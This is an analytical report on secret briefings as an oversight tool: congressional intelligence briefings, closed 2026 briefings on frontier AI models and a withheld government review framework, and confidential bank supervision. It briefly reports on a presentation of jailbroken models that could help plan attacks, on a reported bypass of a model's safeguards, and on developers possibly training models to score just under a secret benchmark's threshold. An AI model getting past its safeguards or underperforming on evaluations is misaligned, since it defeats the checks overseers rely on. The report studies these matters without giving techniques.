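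This seems to have happened in some cases. In 1983 The New York Times reported that the Reagan administration had dropped a CIA plan to overthrow the ruler of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. In 1988 the Senate committee objected to a covert plan against Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, because he might be killed, and the administration abandoned it. Time reported in 2004 that the Bush administration had scaled back a secret plan to influence Iraq's elections after Pelosi, by then the House minority leader, protested to the national security adviser.

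In each case members learned of a specific plan before it went ahead, and they could judge it without technical advice, for example when deciding whether the United States should interfere in an election. The president could cancel the plan on his own authority, so nobody had to pass a law or explain the reasons in public. Rockefeller, by contrast, was dealing with a programme that was already running and that depended on new technology and a disputed reading of the law.

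These successes may be more common than the record suggests. An operation that a president abandons after a quiet objection usually leaves no victims, lawsuit or investigation, so the public never hears of it. Briefings that fail are more likely to become public, since people eventually notice the consequences. The four cases above are therefore better evidence of how secret briefings fail than of how often they fail.

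### The dispute over Venezuela

In early November 2025, hours before the Senate voted on a resolution to block an attack on Venezuela, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave members of Congress a classified briefing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026) cites two people who were there, who said he told members that the United States lacked legal authority to invade and remove President Nicolás Maduro and that an invasion would carry major risks. The Senate narrowly rejected the resolution. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Maduro. The administration sent key members a short notice late that morning, after the raid.

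Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Rubio of lying. Adam Smith, his counterpart on the Armed Services Committee, said he had asked directly whether the military build-up would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory and was told no. Representative Seth Moulton told CNN that officials had denied planning an invasion, the use of ground troops or regime change, according to Arab News' *Democratic US lawmakers say they were misled on Venezuela, demand a plan*.

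Rubio replied that members had asked about an invasion, and that the raid was a law enforcement operation. Later in January, he also told a Senate hearing that officials could not have briefed Congress on the raid because it had not been a realistic possibility until very late in December (The American Legion, 2026). But on the day of the raid, he had told reporters that he and other officials had planned it for months. Both statements could be true if the preparations took months and the opportunity came only in December, but a complete answer to Smith would then have mentioned the preparations.

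Outsiders cannot settle the question because nearly all the published accounts come from members who felt deceived. Most Republicans declined to discuss what officials had said in the briefings. The answer matters because the November vote was close. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican who had considered supporting the resolution before voting against it, said after the raid that Congress should have heard about it earlier. She did not say whether the November briefing had influenced her vote.

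The quarrel was part of a wider breakdown. Roll Call's *Pentagon official's 'contemptuous' briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026) reports that members of both parties complained in September 2026 about a Pentagon briefing that was officially about defence strategy but dealt largely with the war in Iran. Banco and Landay's *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (2026) reports that the flow of intelligence to Congress and between agencies slowed during Trump's second term and at times stopped, citing eight current and former officials and people familiar with the matter.

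Democrats won both chambers in November, and Curlee (2026) argues in *After Good Faith* that the new Congress should demand answers about how the administration has treated the intelligence agencies. The committee chairs who take over in January will be able to subpoena the planning papers for the Caracas raid, which should show whether Rubio's answers in November were accurate.

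## Closed briefings on frontier AI in 2026

Intelligence agencies gave most of the secret briefings that Congress has argued about since the 1970s, but in 2026 members of Congress heard about new AI models mostly from the companies that sell them. Journalists have reported the dates and some of the subjects of these briefings, often citing anonymous aides, so the public knows much more about who attended than about what the speakers said.

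### Mythos and the Homeland Security Committee

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and gave access only to a small group of partners. OpenAI released its own hacking-capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. On 23 April the two companies briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

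A committee aide told Axios that the sessions covered the new models, their implications for critical infrastructure such as power and water, and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had also briefed the White House and other House and Senate committees that week. The aide did not say what the classified part concerned. A developer's own test results do not start out as government secrets, so it may have concerned China or the agencies' use of the models.

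In the same week, members of the committee saw a presentation on jailbroken models, whose built-in safeguards have been bypassed. The presenters showed how these models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Republican, afterwards called it "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said most of it was "readily off the shelf" and that Congress was "light years behind". If Ogles was right, the members learned something that was already public, much as British parliamentarians did from ControlAI.

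The White House also held private meetings about Mythos and similar models. In the last week of April, its Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, met technology and security companies and then their trade groups, Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

On 13 May Anthropic gave the Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos. Members watched it find software vulnerabilities and reason about them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. They asked about keeping advanced chips from China, about safeguards, and about the risks to water systems and local governments. They also asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon was affecting other agencies' use of its models. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency,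 reportedly did not have full access to Mythos, while the NSA did.

An aide who attended said that the demonstration "reinforced the urgency" of getting the best American models to federal cyber defenders. This conclusion is reasonable, but it also suits a company hoping to supply those defenders. The members who had seen the jailbreaking presentation talked about guardrails instead, and in both cases members took the lesson that the demonstration made vivid.

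Several of the people best placed to follow up missed the briefing, CyberScoop reported in *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. They included Ogles; Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat; and Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee. Ogles said he planned a hearing related to Mythos. Ramirez's office said staff would tell her what had happened, which they could do because the session was closed but apparently not classified. Committee Democrats also asked Anthropic for a classified briefing. They might have learned more from it about which agencies were using Mythos and what those agencies had found, but they could have repeated less of it. It is unclear whether they got the briefing.

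By mid-May General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA, had briefed Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Tom Cotton, its Republican chairman, on Mythos. The NSA had the model and could test it, so Rudd could tell the senators things that a company's sales and policy staff could not or would not. Warner gave no details of the briefing.

### The June shutdown

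On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public that week. It could not check its users' nationalities in time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

The department did not publicly explain its decision. Duncan (2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*) reported that Amazon had told the government about a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought this had prompted the order and disputed how serious the finding was. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked what risk the department had seen, what analysis officials had done beforehand, and whether Anthropic's models really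 differed from other companies'.

The spring sessions had taught members of Congress what a model could do, but the June decision depended on how officials judge when a model is too dangerous to leave online. Anthropic could not have told Congress how officials make that judgment, because it didn't know either.

The government and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of approved partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. During the same period, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request, without a public order.

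### Altman's visit in July

On 21 July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would brief the administration and members of Congress the following week. The briefings would partly cover OpenAI's next family of models and their effect on work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was due in Washington a week before Altman to lobby for an independent body to vet AI models.

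The White House part of Altman's visit seems to have taken place. The title of a video that accompanied CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* refers to Altman meeting "key White House advisers" to discuss AI development. There seems to be no public account of what he told them, or of any briefing for members of Congress.

### A framework that few people have read

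President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, between the Mythos demonstration and the shutdown. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, classifies the NSA's benchmarking process. It neither classifies nor requires anyone to publish the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers show covered models to the government and choose, with officials, the "trusted partners" who get early access.

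Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to a draft of the White House's AI model evaluation framework in late July, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day, officials went through it with a group of companies that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) wrote in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that some smaller companies also attended. But Gold (2026) reported a month later in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations.

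What the public knows about the contents comes from people familiar with that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, pieced together the main points:

- A model is covered if it is closed (outsiders cannot download its weights), has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions.
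- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, rather than early versions.
- Officials from several agencies will run the review, with no single agency in charge.
- During the review, models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, with limits on which employees may use them.

Nolan reads the last point as a possible restriction on a company's own staff, which would mean that the government has begun to limit the internal use of unreleased models. If it applies only to government testers, it is an ordinary security measure. A congressional aide drafting a bill on internal use would need to know which reading is correct, but can't look it up.

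### The case for secrecy and the objections

The administration has a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Publishing the test questions would show hostile governments which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't obviously extend to the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and who gets access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports a different reason for withholding it, from a White House official who said that the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. This amounts to saying that the government may keep the framework private, without explaining why it should.

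Washington defenders of the administration's approach told CNN's Hadas Gold, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, that officials need flexibility because fixed rules for such a fast-moving technology would soon be out of date. A Semafor columnist agreed with critics that the secrecy does not inspire confidence, but thought there was not much of a process to hide yet. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a strong reason against publishing a short, provisional document and revising it later.

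Developers have said more about why they restrict their models than about why they brief officials in private. Anthropic said it was holding back Mythos because attackers could use it, and the same reason applies to a detailed account of the flaws the model has found. Companies also gain from the framework's privacy because those taking part know the rules and their competitors don't. Even so, CNN reported in late August, citing people familiar with the matter, that people inside the AI companies were still confused about which models the government would review.

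Five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August, before the White House announced that the framework was finished. In the letter, published by Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026), they argued that secrecy was harming American companies because customers who cannot predict when the government will switch off an American model may choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June shutdown, though this is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons. They also argued on constitutional grounds that officials owed Congress an account of how they were using export-control powers, since Congress had delegated those powers to the executive branch.

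They asked nine questions, including which standards and legal powers officials relied on, who made the decisions, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a restriction. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Members could have quoted the main text in a hearing while any classified details stayed in the annex.

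Smaller developers worry about competition. The reported framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and companies that make them fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others noted that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up by putting fewer obstacles in their way. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that Washington worries about most. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and an advocate of open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). No public evidence connects his visit with the exclusion, but outsiders can't rule out a connection. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry's influence on the framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House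 on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

Advocacy groups made similar complaints. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that he might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but argued that members of Congress needed to see the government's existing arrangements before writing their own. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed, had called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in a civilian framework, said AI governance belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

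### The lawsuit over the framework

The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued on 1 September after agencies produced nothing. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), its lawyers argued that several people faced decisions that could not wait, including California legislators who were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

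On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any records, although the administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

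The office cited three exemptions from the Act for those seven pages. They cover properly classified information, information that another statute protects, and, for the third, mainly internal deliberations and legal advice. The classification claim seems to conflict with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain a classified detail such as the threshold for covered models. In the second case, they could probably have blacked out the detail and released the rest, but the office said that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The deliberations claim is also surprising, since that exemption usually protects drafts and advice, and the White House had called the framework complete and discussed it with companies. A judge could reject either claim and still uphold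 the refusal on another ground.

The White House does not appear to have released the framework since then. The document's length suggests that it is an outline rather than a detailed rulebook.

### What members of Congress could do with what they heard

The table applies the five tests of an actionable understanding to the May demonstration and to what members of Congress know about the framework.

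| Test | Demonstration of Mythos | Review framework |
|---|---|---|
| New? | Partly. Anthropic had announced the model's abilities, but members saw them in use | Yes, though only through press reports |
| Complete, with dissent? | Unknown | No. Key definitions and the list of trusted partners are missing |
| Checkable? | Not by the committee | No, without the text |
| Lawful to discuss and use? | Apparently, since the session was not described as classified | Press reports, yes, but officials need not confirm them |
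| Early enough? | Yes, for legislation. No help with the June shutdown | No, for California's votes. Possibly, for a federal law |

A demonstration can persuade members that a danger is real, which is useful when few of them have used such a model. But a company chooses which demonstration to give, and a single successful attack doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much help the model needed, or whether a cheaper model could have done the same. Members would need that information to decide where to set a law's threshold, and they would need someone with enough access to check it. CISA would have been an obvious choice to do this for a committee that oversees it, but it could not use the model fully.

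Some legislators proposed binding rules in the following months. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Rudd's briefing may have convinced him that the NSA could carry out these reviews, but Warner helps oversee the agency and could have reached that view without it. By then he also had plenty of public reasons to act, including the shutdown and the Hugging Face break-in. His letter of 3 August relied on public facts. Either Rudd had not told him the standards for restricting a model, or Warner knew them and wanted an answer he could use openly.

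Lawmakers responded faster to OpenAI's public disclosure of that break-in than to the May demonstration. Within days, Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, according to Lieu's office. The known next steps after the demonstration were a planned hearing and a request for another briefing. This comparison favours public disclosure, but an attack on a real company is more alarming than a demonstration however it is disclosed, and Lieu already had an interest in AI.

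Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a political group focused on AI safety, told CNN in August that "nobody" in Congress had considered AI regulation an immediate priority six months earlier, and that a growing number now did. The private briefings and the public incidents both took place during those six months, so his observation doesn't show how much either contributed to the change.

The public has a list of the subjects covered in April's classified sessions, but no account of what the companies said about them. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the companies described their failures as well as their successes, or whether any employee disagreed with their account. Publishing the dates, speakers and attendees of such sessions would let members who missed one find out whom to ask, but it would not answer these questions.

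## Confidential information in bank supervision

Members of Congress who watched Anthropic's demonstration in May saw what the company chose to show them, whereas bank examiners decide what to inspect. American law lets examiners read any of a bank's records and question its staff under oath, and a banker who lies to them commits a crime. Examiners keep nearly everything they learn secret. Banking therefore shows how well a confidential channel works when the overseer has the access that AI overseers lack.

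### How examiners collect information and use it

Three federal agencies share most of the work of bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines banks with a national charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines many of the banks with a state charter. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, examines the other state banks and the companies that own banks.

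Before a visit, examiners ask the bank for documents such as loan files, internal audits and board minutes. They test the bank's controls, interview its managers and read a sample of the loans to see whether the bank has valued them honestly. At the largest banks, a team of examiners stays all year. Every bank also files quarterly financial statements, most of which are public.

Besides capital and management, examiners score the bank's assets, earnings, liquidity (whether it could pay depositors who want their money at once) and sensitivity to market changes such as rising interest rates. A bank with a poor overall score pays more for deposit insurance, is examined more often and may have to delay expanding.

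When examiners find a fault, they usually start with a written finding, called a "matter requiring attention", in which they tell the bank's directors to correct it. If that fails, the agency can negotiate a private agreement with the bank or issue a formal order that a court can enforce. It can also fine the bank and ban its managers from the industry.

Formal orders are public, but the scores, examination reports, findings and letters are confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that the term generally covers records under the bank examination privilege, which is the agencies' right to keep examiners' opinions out of court cases. The agency owns this information even when a copy is in the bank's files.

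The agencies usually justify the secrecy by arguing, as Prescott does, that it encourages bankers to be candid. Secrecy also reduces the danger of a *run*, in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once, and it lets examiners write bluntly. In 2006 Congress removed another reason for bankers to hold back by letting a bank show its examiner a memo from its lawyers and still withhold the memo from everyone else, including people who are suing the bank.

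Examiners can demand documents even from bankers who don't want to be frank, so candour matters most for what nobody has written down, such as which loan worries the credit officer or whether the directors listen to their risk manager. There seems to be no good estimate of how much of this unwritten information the agencies would lose without secrecy.

The nearest evidence concerns formal enforcement orders, which Congress made public in 1989. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compared orders from before and after the change. Once outsiders could read the orders, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. The orders also contained more boilerplate, and uninsured depositors withdrew money from the banks that received them. Many savings banks failed in the same years, which makes the effect harder to isolate, though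 Kleymenova and Tomy tried to allow for this. They did not measure what bankers told examiners, but their results suggest that secrecy affects examiners as well as bankers, because officials have less reason to hurry when outsiders cannot see how long they take.

### Whether examiners or investors knew more

Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, tested whether government examiners' confidential assessments of large American bank holding companies contained anything that investors did not already know. They compared these assessments with bond and stock market indicators to see which best predicted later changes in a bank's performance.

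The confidential assessments were generally less accurate than either market, except when they came from a recent on-site inspection. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had some information that would have improved the other's forecasts. Supervisors' views and share prices were largely unrelated. Berger and colleagues think incentives partly explain this. A deposit insurer and a bondholder both worry mainly about whether the bank will fail, whereas shareholders also gain when a risky bet pays off.

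An assessment from an old inspection is at a disadvantage because investors can update their views every day. The comparison may also be unfair to supervisors because, if a low score pushes a bank to fix its problems, its performance will improve and the score will look like a bad forecast.

Berger and Davies found in 1998 that the market tended to react before examiners' upgrades but after their downgrades. Examiners' private knowledge therefore seems to be mostly bad news, which a bank has the most reason to hide. Together, the two studies support confidential inspection, provided that officials visit often and somebody uses the findings before they go out of date.

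### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let the bank keep listing most of them at roughly what it had paid, because it said it would hold them until they matured, but it had to state their market value in the notes. In its accounts for 2022, the market value of these bonds was about $15 billion below the listed value, and the bank had about $16 billion of shareholders' capital to absorb losses. Accounts published in November 2022 had already shown a similar loss in value.

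Anyone who read the notes could work out that the bank would be close to insolvent if it had to sell the bonds. Byrne Hobart, who writes a finance newsletter, pointed this out in February 2023. The bank's share price had fallen by about two-thirds during 2022, though other technology-related shares fell too. Most depositors kept their money in the bank until 8 March 2023, when it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

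The examiners knew things that the accounts left out. According to the news report *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, the Fed's April 2023 review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no finding on them until November 2022. In spring 2022, the bank's own model had shown a risk from rising rates, until managers changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. The Fed began working on an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished when the bank failed.

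The Federal Reserve (2023) listed the bank's directors and managers first among the causes. But it also concluded that its own supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew, and that they did too little to make the bank correct the problems they had identified. Better information would have fixed only the supervisors' failure to see how vulnerable the bank was.

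Before 2022, the examiners probably underestimated the combined risk of falling bond prices and depositors who could all withdraw at once. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Fed's inspector general, an internal watchdog, recommended guidance that would make examiners consider future risks and relevant financial indicators. By the summer of 2022, however, examiners knew enough to act and had the power to, for example by ordering the bank to raise capital. The news report says the reviews partly blamed the delay on a change in supervisory culture under Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision until 2021. It also describes similar delays at Signature Bank in New York, which failed the same weekend and had a different federal supervisor, the FDIC.

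Secrecy probably made the delay easier, because no depositor, journalist or senator knew to ask why 31 findings were open. Publishing them in the summer of 2022 would have been dangerous, since customers might have run. But the losses on the bonds were smaller then, and investors might still have been willing to provide new capital, so nobody can know whether publication would have led to a run or to new capital.

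After the bank failed, the Fed released previously confidential examination documents along with its review. The law also requires an inspector general to publish a review when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund.

### Stress tests that regulators published

A *stress test* estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether its capital would cover the loss. In early 2009, when investors feared that several large American banks were insolvent, the government tested the 19 largest. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described the process in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025). Regulators wrote a scenario that included a further severe fall in house prices, and built models to estimate loss rates for each kind of loan under it. They went back and forth with each bank about what it held, then worked out how much capital it would need to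 keep lending. They published the scenario, the basic method and every bank's results. According to Dogra and Rhee (2017), the results included each bank's projected losses by type of asset.

On 24 April 2009, officials privately gave the banks their stress test results and asked them to keep the results confidential. They had not yet decided how much to publish in May. That day Keith Hennessey, who had been President George W. Bush's economic adviser, wrote in *Should bank stress test results be public* (Hennessey, 2009) that publication had a small chance of causing a panic and a much larger chance of leaving markets somewhat better informed. He also doubted that officials could keep the results quiet for ten days. Bank of America's shortfall did leak to the press shortly before the official release on 7 May.

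The stress test projected losses of up to $600 billion and found that ten of the banks together needed $75 billion in new capital. The Treasury had promised to supply any of this capital they could not raise from investors. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), measured how share prices reacted. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and banks with unexpectedly large gaps did worse on the stock market.

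European regulators published tests in July 2010 and July 2011 that had much less happy results.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall | Banks that passed and soon needed rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion | None |
| Europe, 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | Allied Irish Banks, Bank of Ireland |
| Europe, 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | Dexia, Bankia |

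Two Irish banks passed the European stress test in July 2010. Four months later, Ireland had to ask for an international loan, largely because of losses in its banking system. Dexia passed the 2011 test comfortably, but within three months the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments were breaking it up. Bankia also passed in 2011, and Spain took it over in 2012.

The European tests mostly left out what investors feared most, that a government such as Greece's would not repay its debts. The 2010 test, for instance, applied losses to government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, but banks held most of theirs for the long term. European governments also had no common fund to cover banks' capital shortfalls. A harsher test would have left the weakest governments with bills they could not pay, which gave officials a reason to design a lenient one.

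The 2011 test was still useful to careful readers, because regulators published thousands of figures for each bank, including how many bonds it held from each country. An analyst who thought that Greece would default could enter her own loss estimates and recalculate the result. But publication depended on the banks' consent. Helaba, a German public-sector bank, refused to let the regulator publish its figures after a dispute over what counted as capital.

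### When publishing test results helps

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, conclude that publishing the results is good on balance because it makes the financial system more stable, though it can make individual banks behave worse. Publication lets investors charge a risky bank more for its funding. It also lets the public judge whether supervisors are doing their job, which the public could not do with Silicon Valley Bank.

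The harms of publishing test results are less obvious. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose 100, but not which one. Each would pay 10 into a shared fund to cover the loss. If a test reveals the unlucky bank beforehand, the other nine will keep their money and that bank will fail. Publication may also lead managers to choose assets that look good in the test over assets that would earn more over time. Depositors may overreact to a bad result, withdrawing money from a bank they think is sound because they expect other people to do the same.

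Traders may also do less research of their own when the government publishes so much. Supervisors would then learn less from market prices. That would matter a great deal if, as Berger and colleagues found, market prices usually reflect more information than supervisors have.

According to a summary in Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra advise regulators to keep their test models secret so that banks don't "study to the test". But they recommend publishing each bank's holdings in detail, by type of asset, country and maturity, so that investors can tell whether a bank has gamed the test. The European experience supports this advice, since the holdings published there turned out to be more informative than the pass results.

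### The Fed's decision to publish its models

The Fed has since gone against part of that advice. It sets large banks' capital requirements partly by their stress-test results, and bankers objected to a binding rule they could not read or challenge. Their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish each year's scenarios by 15 October of the previous year, with at least 30 days for comment, and full documentation of its models by 15 May, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025) explains. It would have to respond to comments on material model changes before using them.

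Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, voted against the package. He warned that banks would game a published test and that it would become "an ossified exercise" that gave false comfort. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would leave the test-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. In his dissent, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) complained that the test was already stagnating because the requirements would no longer reflect the banks' current risks.

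The Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 and will also average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering their overall level, 鲍 (Bao Yilong) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The same report quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, who thinks the Fed should stop using this test to set capital requirements and use it flexibly to find weaknesses.

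Appel's suggestion would separate two conflicting uses of tests. When a test result costs a company money by law, the company can fairly ask to see the method and dispute it. But officials who want to discover a weakness that the company has overlooked or hidden will do better with questions it has not prepared for.

### Suspicious activity reports

Examiners look for information themselves, but banks must also report some without being asked. When a bank suspects that a customer is laundering money, it has to file a *suspicious activity report* with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. It may not tell the customer, and the law protects it from being sued for reporting. American financial institutions filed 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

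Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains why banks may file too many reports of suspicious transactions. Banks pay fines for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. The higher the fine, the less suspicious a transaction has to be before a bank reports it, and the less the government learns from each report.

In an invented example, a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its software marks 100 transfers as very suspicious, and 50 of them are laundering. It marks another 900 as slightly odd, of which 45 are laundering. The other 9,000 look ordinary, but 5 of them are laundering. Each report costs the bank $50 in staff time, and the bank pays a fine for every case of laundering it fails to report. It therefore reports a transfer whenever the fine, multiplied by the chance that the transfer is laundering, exceeds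 $50. Investigators have time to look into 100 reports, chosen at random.

| Fine per missed case | Transfers the bank reports | Share that are laundering | Cases investigators catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $2,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | About 10 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every transfer. The reports then include every case of laundering, but investigators can do no better than picking transfers at random. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, which would give banks a reason to leave out the weak ones. His result depends on the assumption that a bank can only report a transfer or not report it. If the bank also ranked its reports honestly, investigators could start at the top of the list, and the extra reports would mostly waste the bank's time.

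Pressure on banks can produce useful reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used Italian data to compare changes in reporting at inspected and uninspected banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because an inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine punishes the bank only for cases it missed, although Gara and colleagues did not compare inspections with fines.

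### Lighter examinations and looser secrecy in 2026

In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limit "lookbacks", or reviews of a bank's past conduct, as Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported. This could stop examiners from burying serious problems under minor ones. It could also discourage them from writing findings about weak management before the weakness has cost anything, and several of the findings at Silicon Valley Bank were of this kind. (The Fed supervised that bank, so these standards would not have applied to it.)

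In September the agencies also made more community banks eligible for examination every 18 months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Berger and colleagues studied much larger banks, but if their result holds for small ones, examiners will spend more of each cycle relying on information that investors or depositors could improve on.

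The agencies have also reconsidered who may see confidential supervisory information. On 30 June the FDIC proposed its first major update of the rules in about three decades, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026), and the OCC followed in August. According to Simpson Thacher, banks could generally share the information with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time. The OCC (2026) says its version balances the open relationship with banks that supervision needs against the transparency that holds the agency accountable. But the proposals would mainly let more businesses see the information, so they would do little for depositors or journalists.

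Senator Bill Hagerty asked the regulators to let banks share confidential supervisory information, in confidence, with members of Congress, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*. Legislators could then hear a bank's complaints about its examiners, but a bank has more reason to complain about a harsh examiner than about a lenient one.

An agency can also keep a promise of secrecy only if its computers are secure. The OCC disclosed in 2025 that intruders had spent more than a year reading its officials' email, some of it about banks' financial condition, and a few large banks reportedly cut back on what they sent it electronically. According to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026), the agencies now plan to limit how they transmit and store the most sensitive material, review some of it at the bank instead,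 and tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises their data. AI developers have at least as much to lose if a government tester's files on an unreleased model leak.

### What carries over to AI

AI overseers have no permanent examiners. CAISI tests the models that developers agree to provide, so its tests resemble inspections, but it has no right to decide when to visit or which files to open. Just after an evaluation, its testers may know more than any outsider, but this advantage will fade quickly because developers update their models far more often than banks change their business. Proposals to place resident auditors in AI companies are partly a response to this problem.

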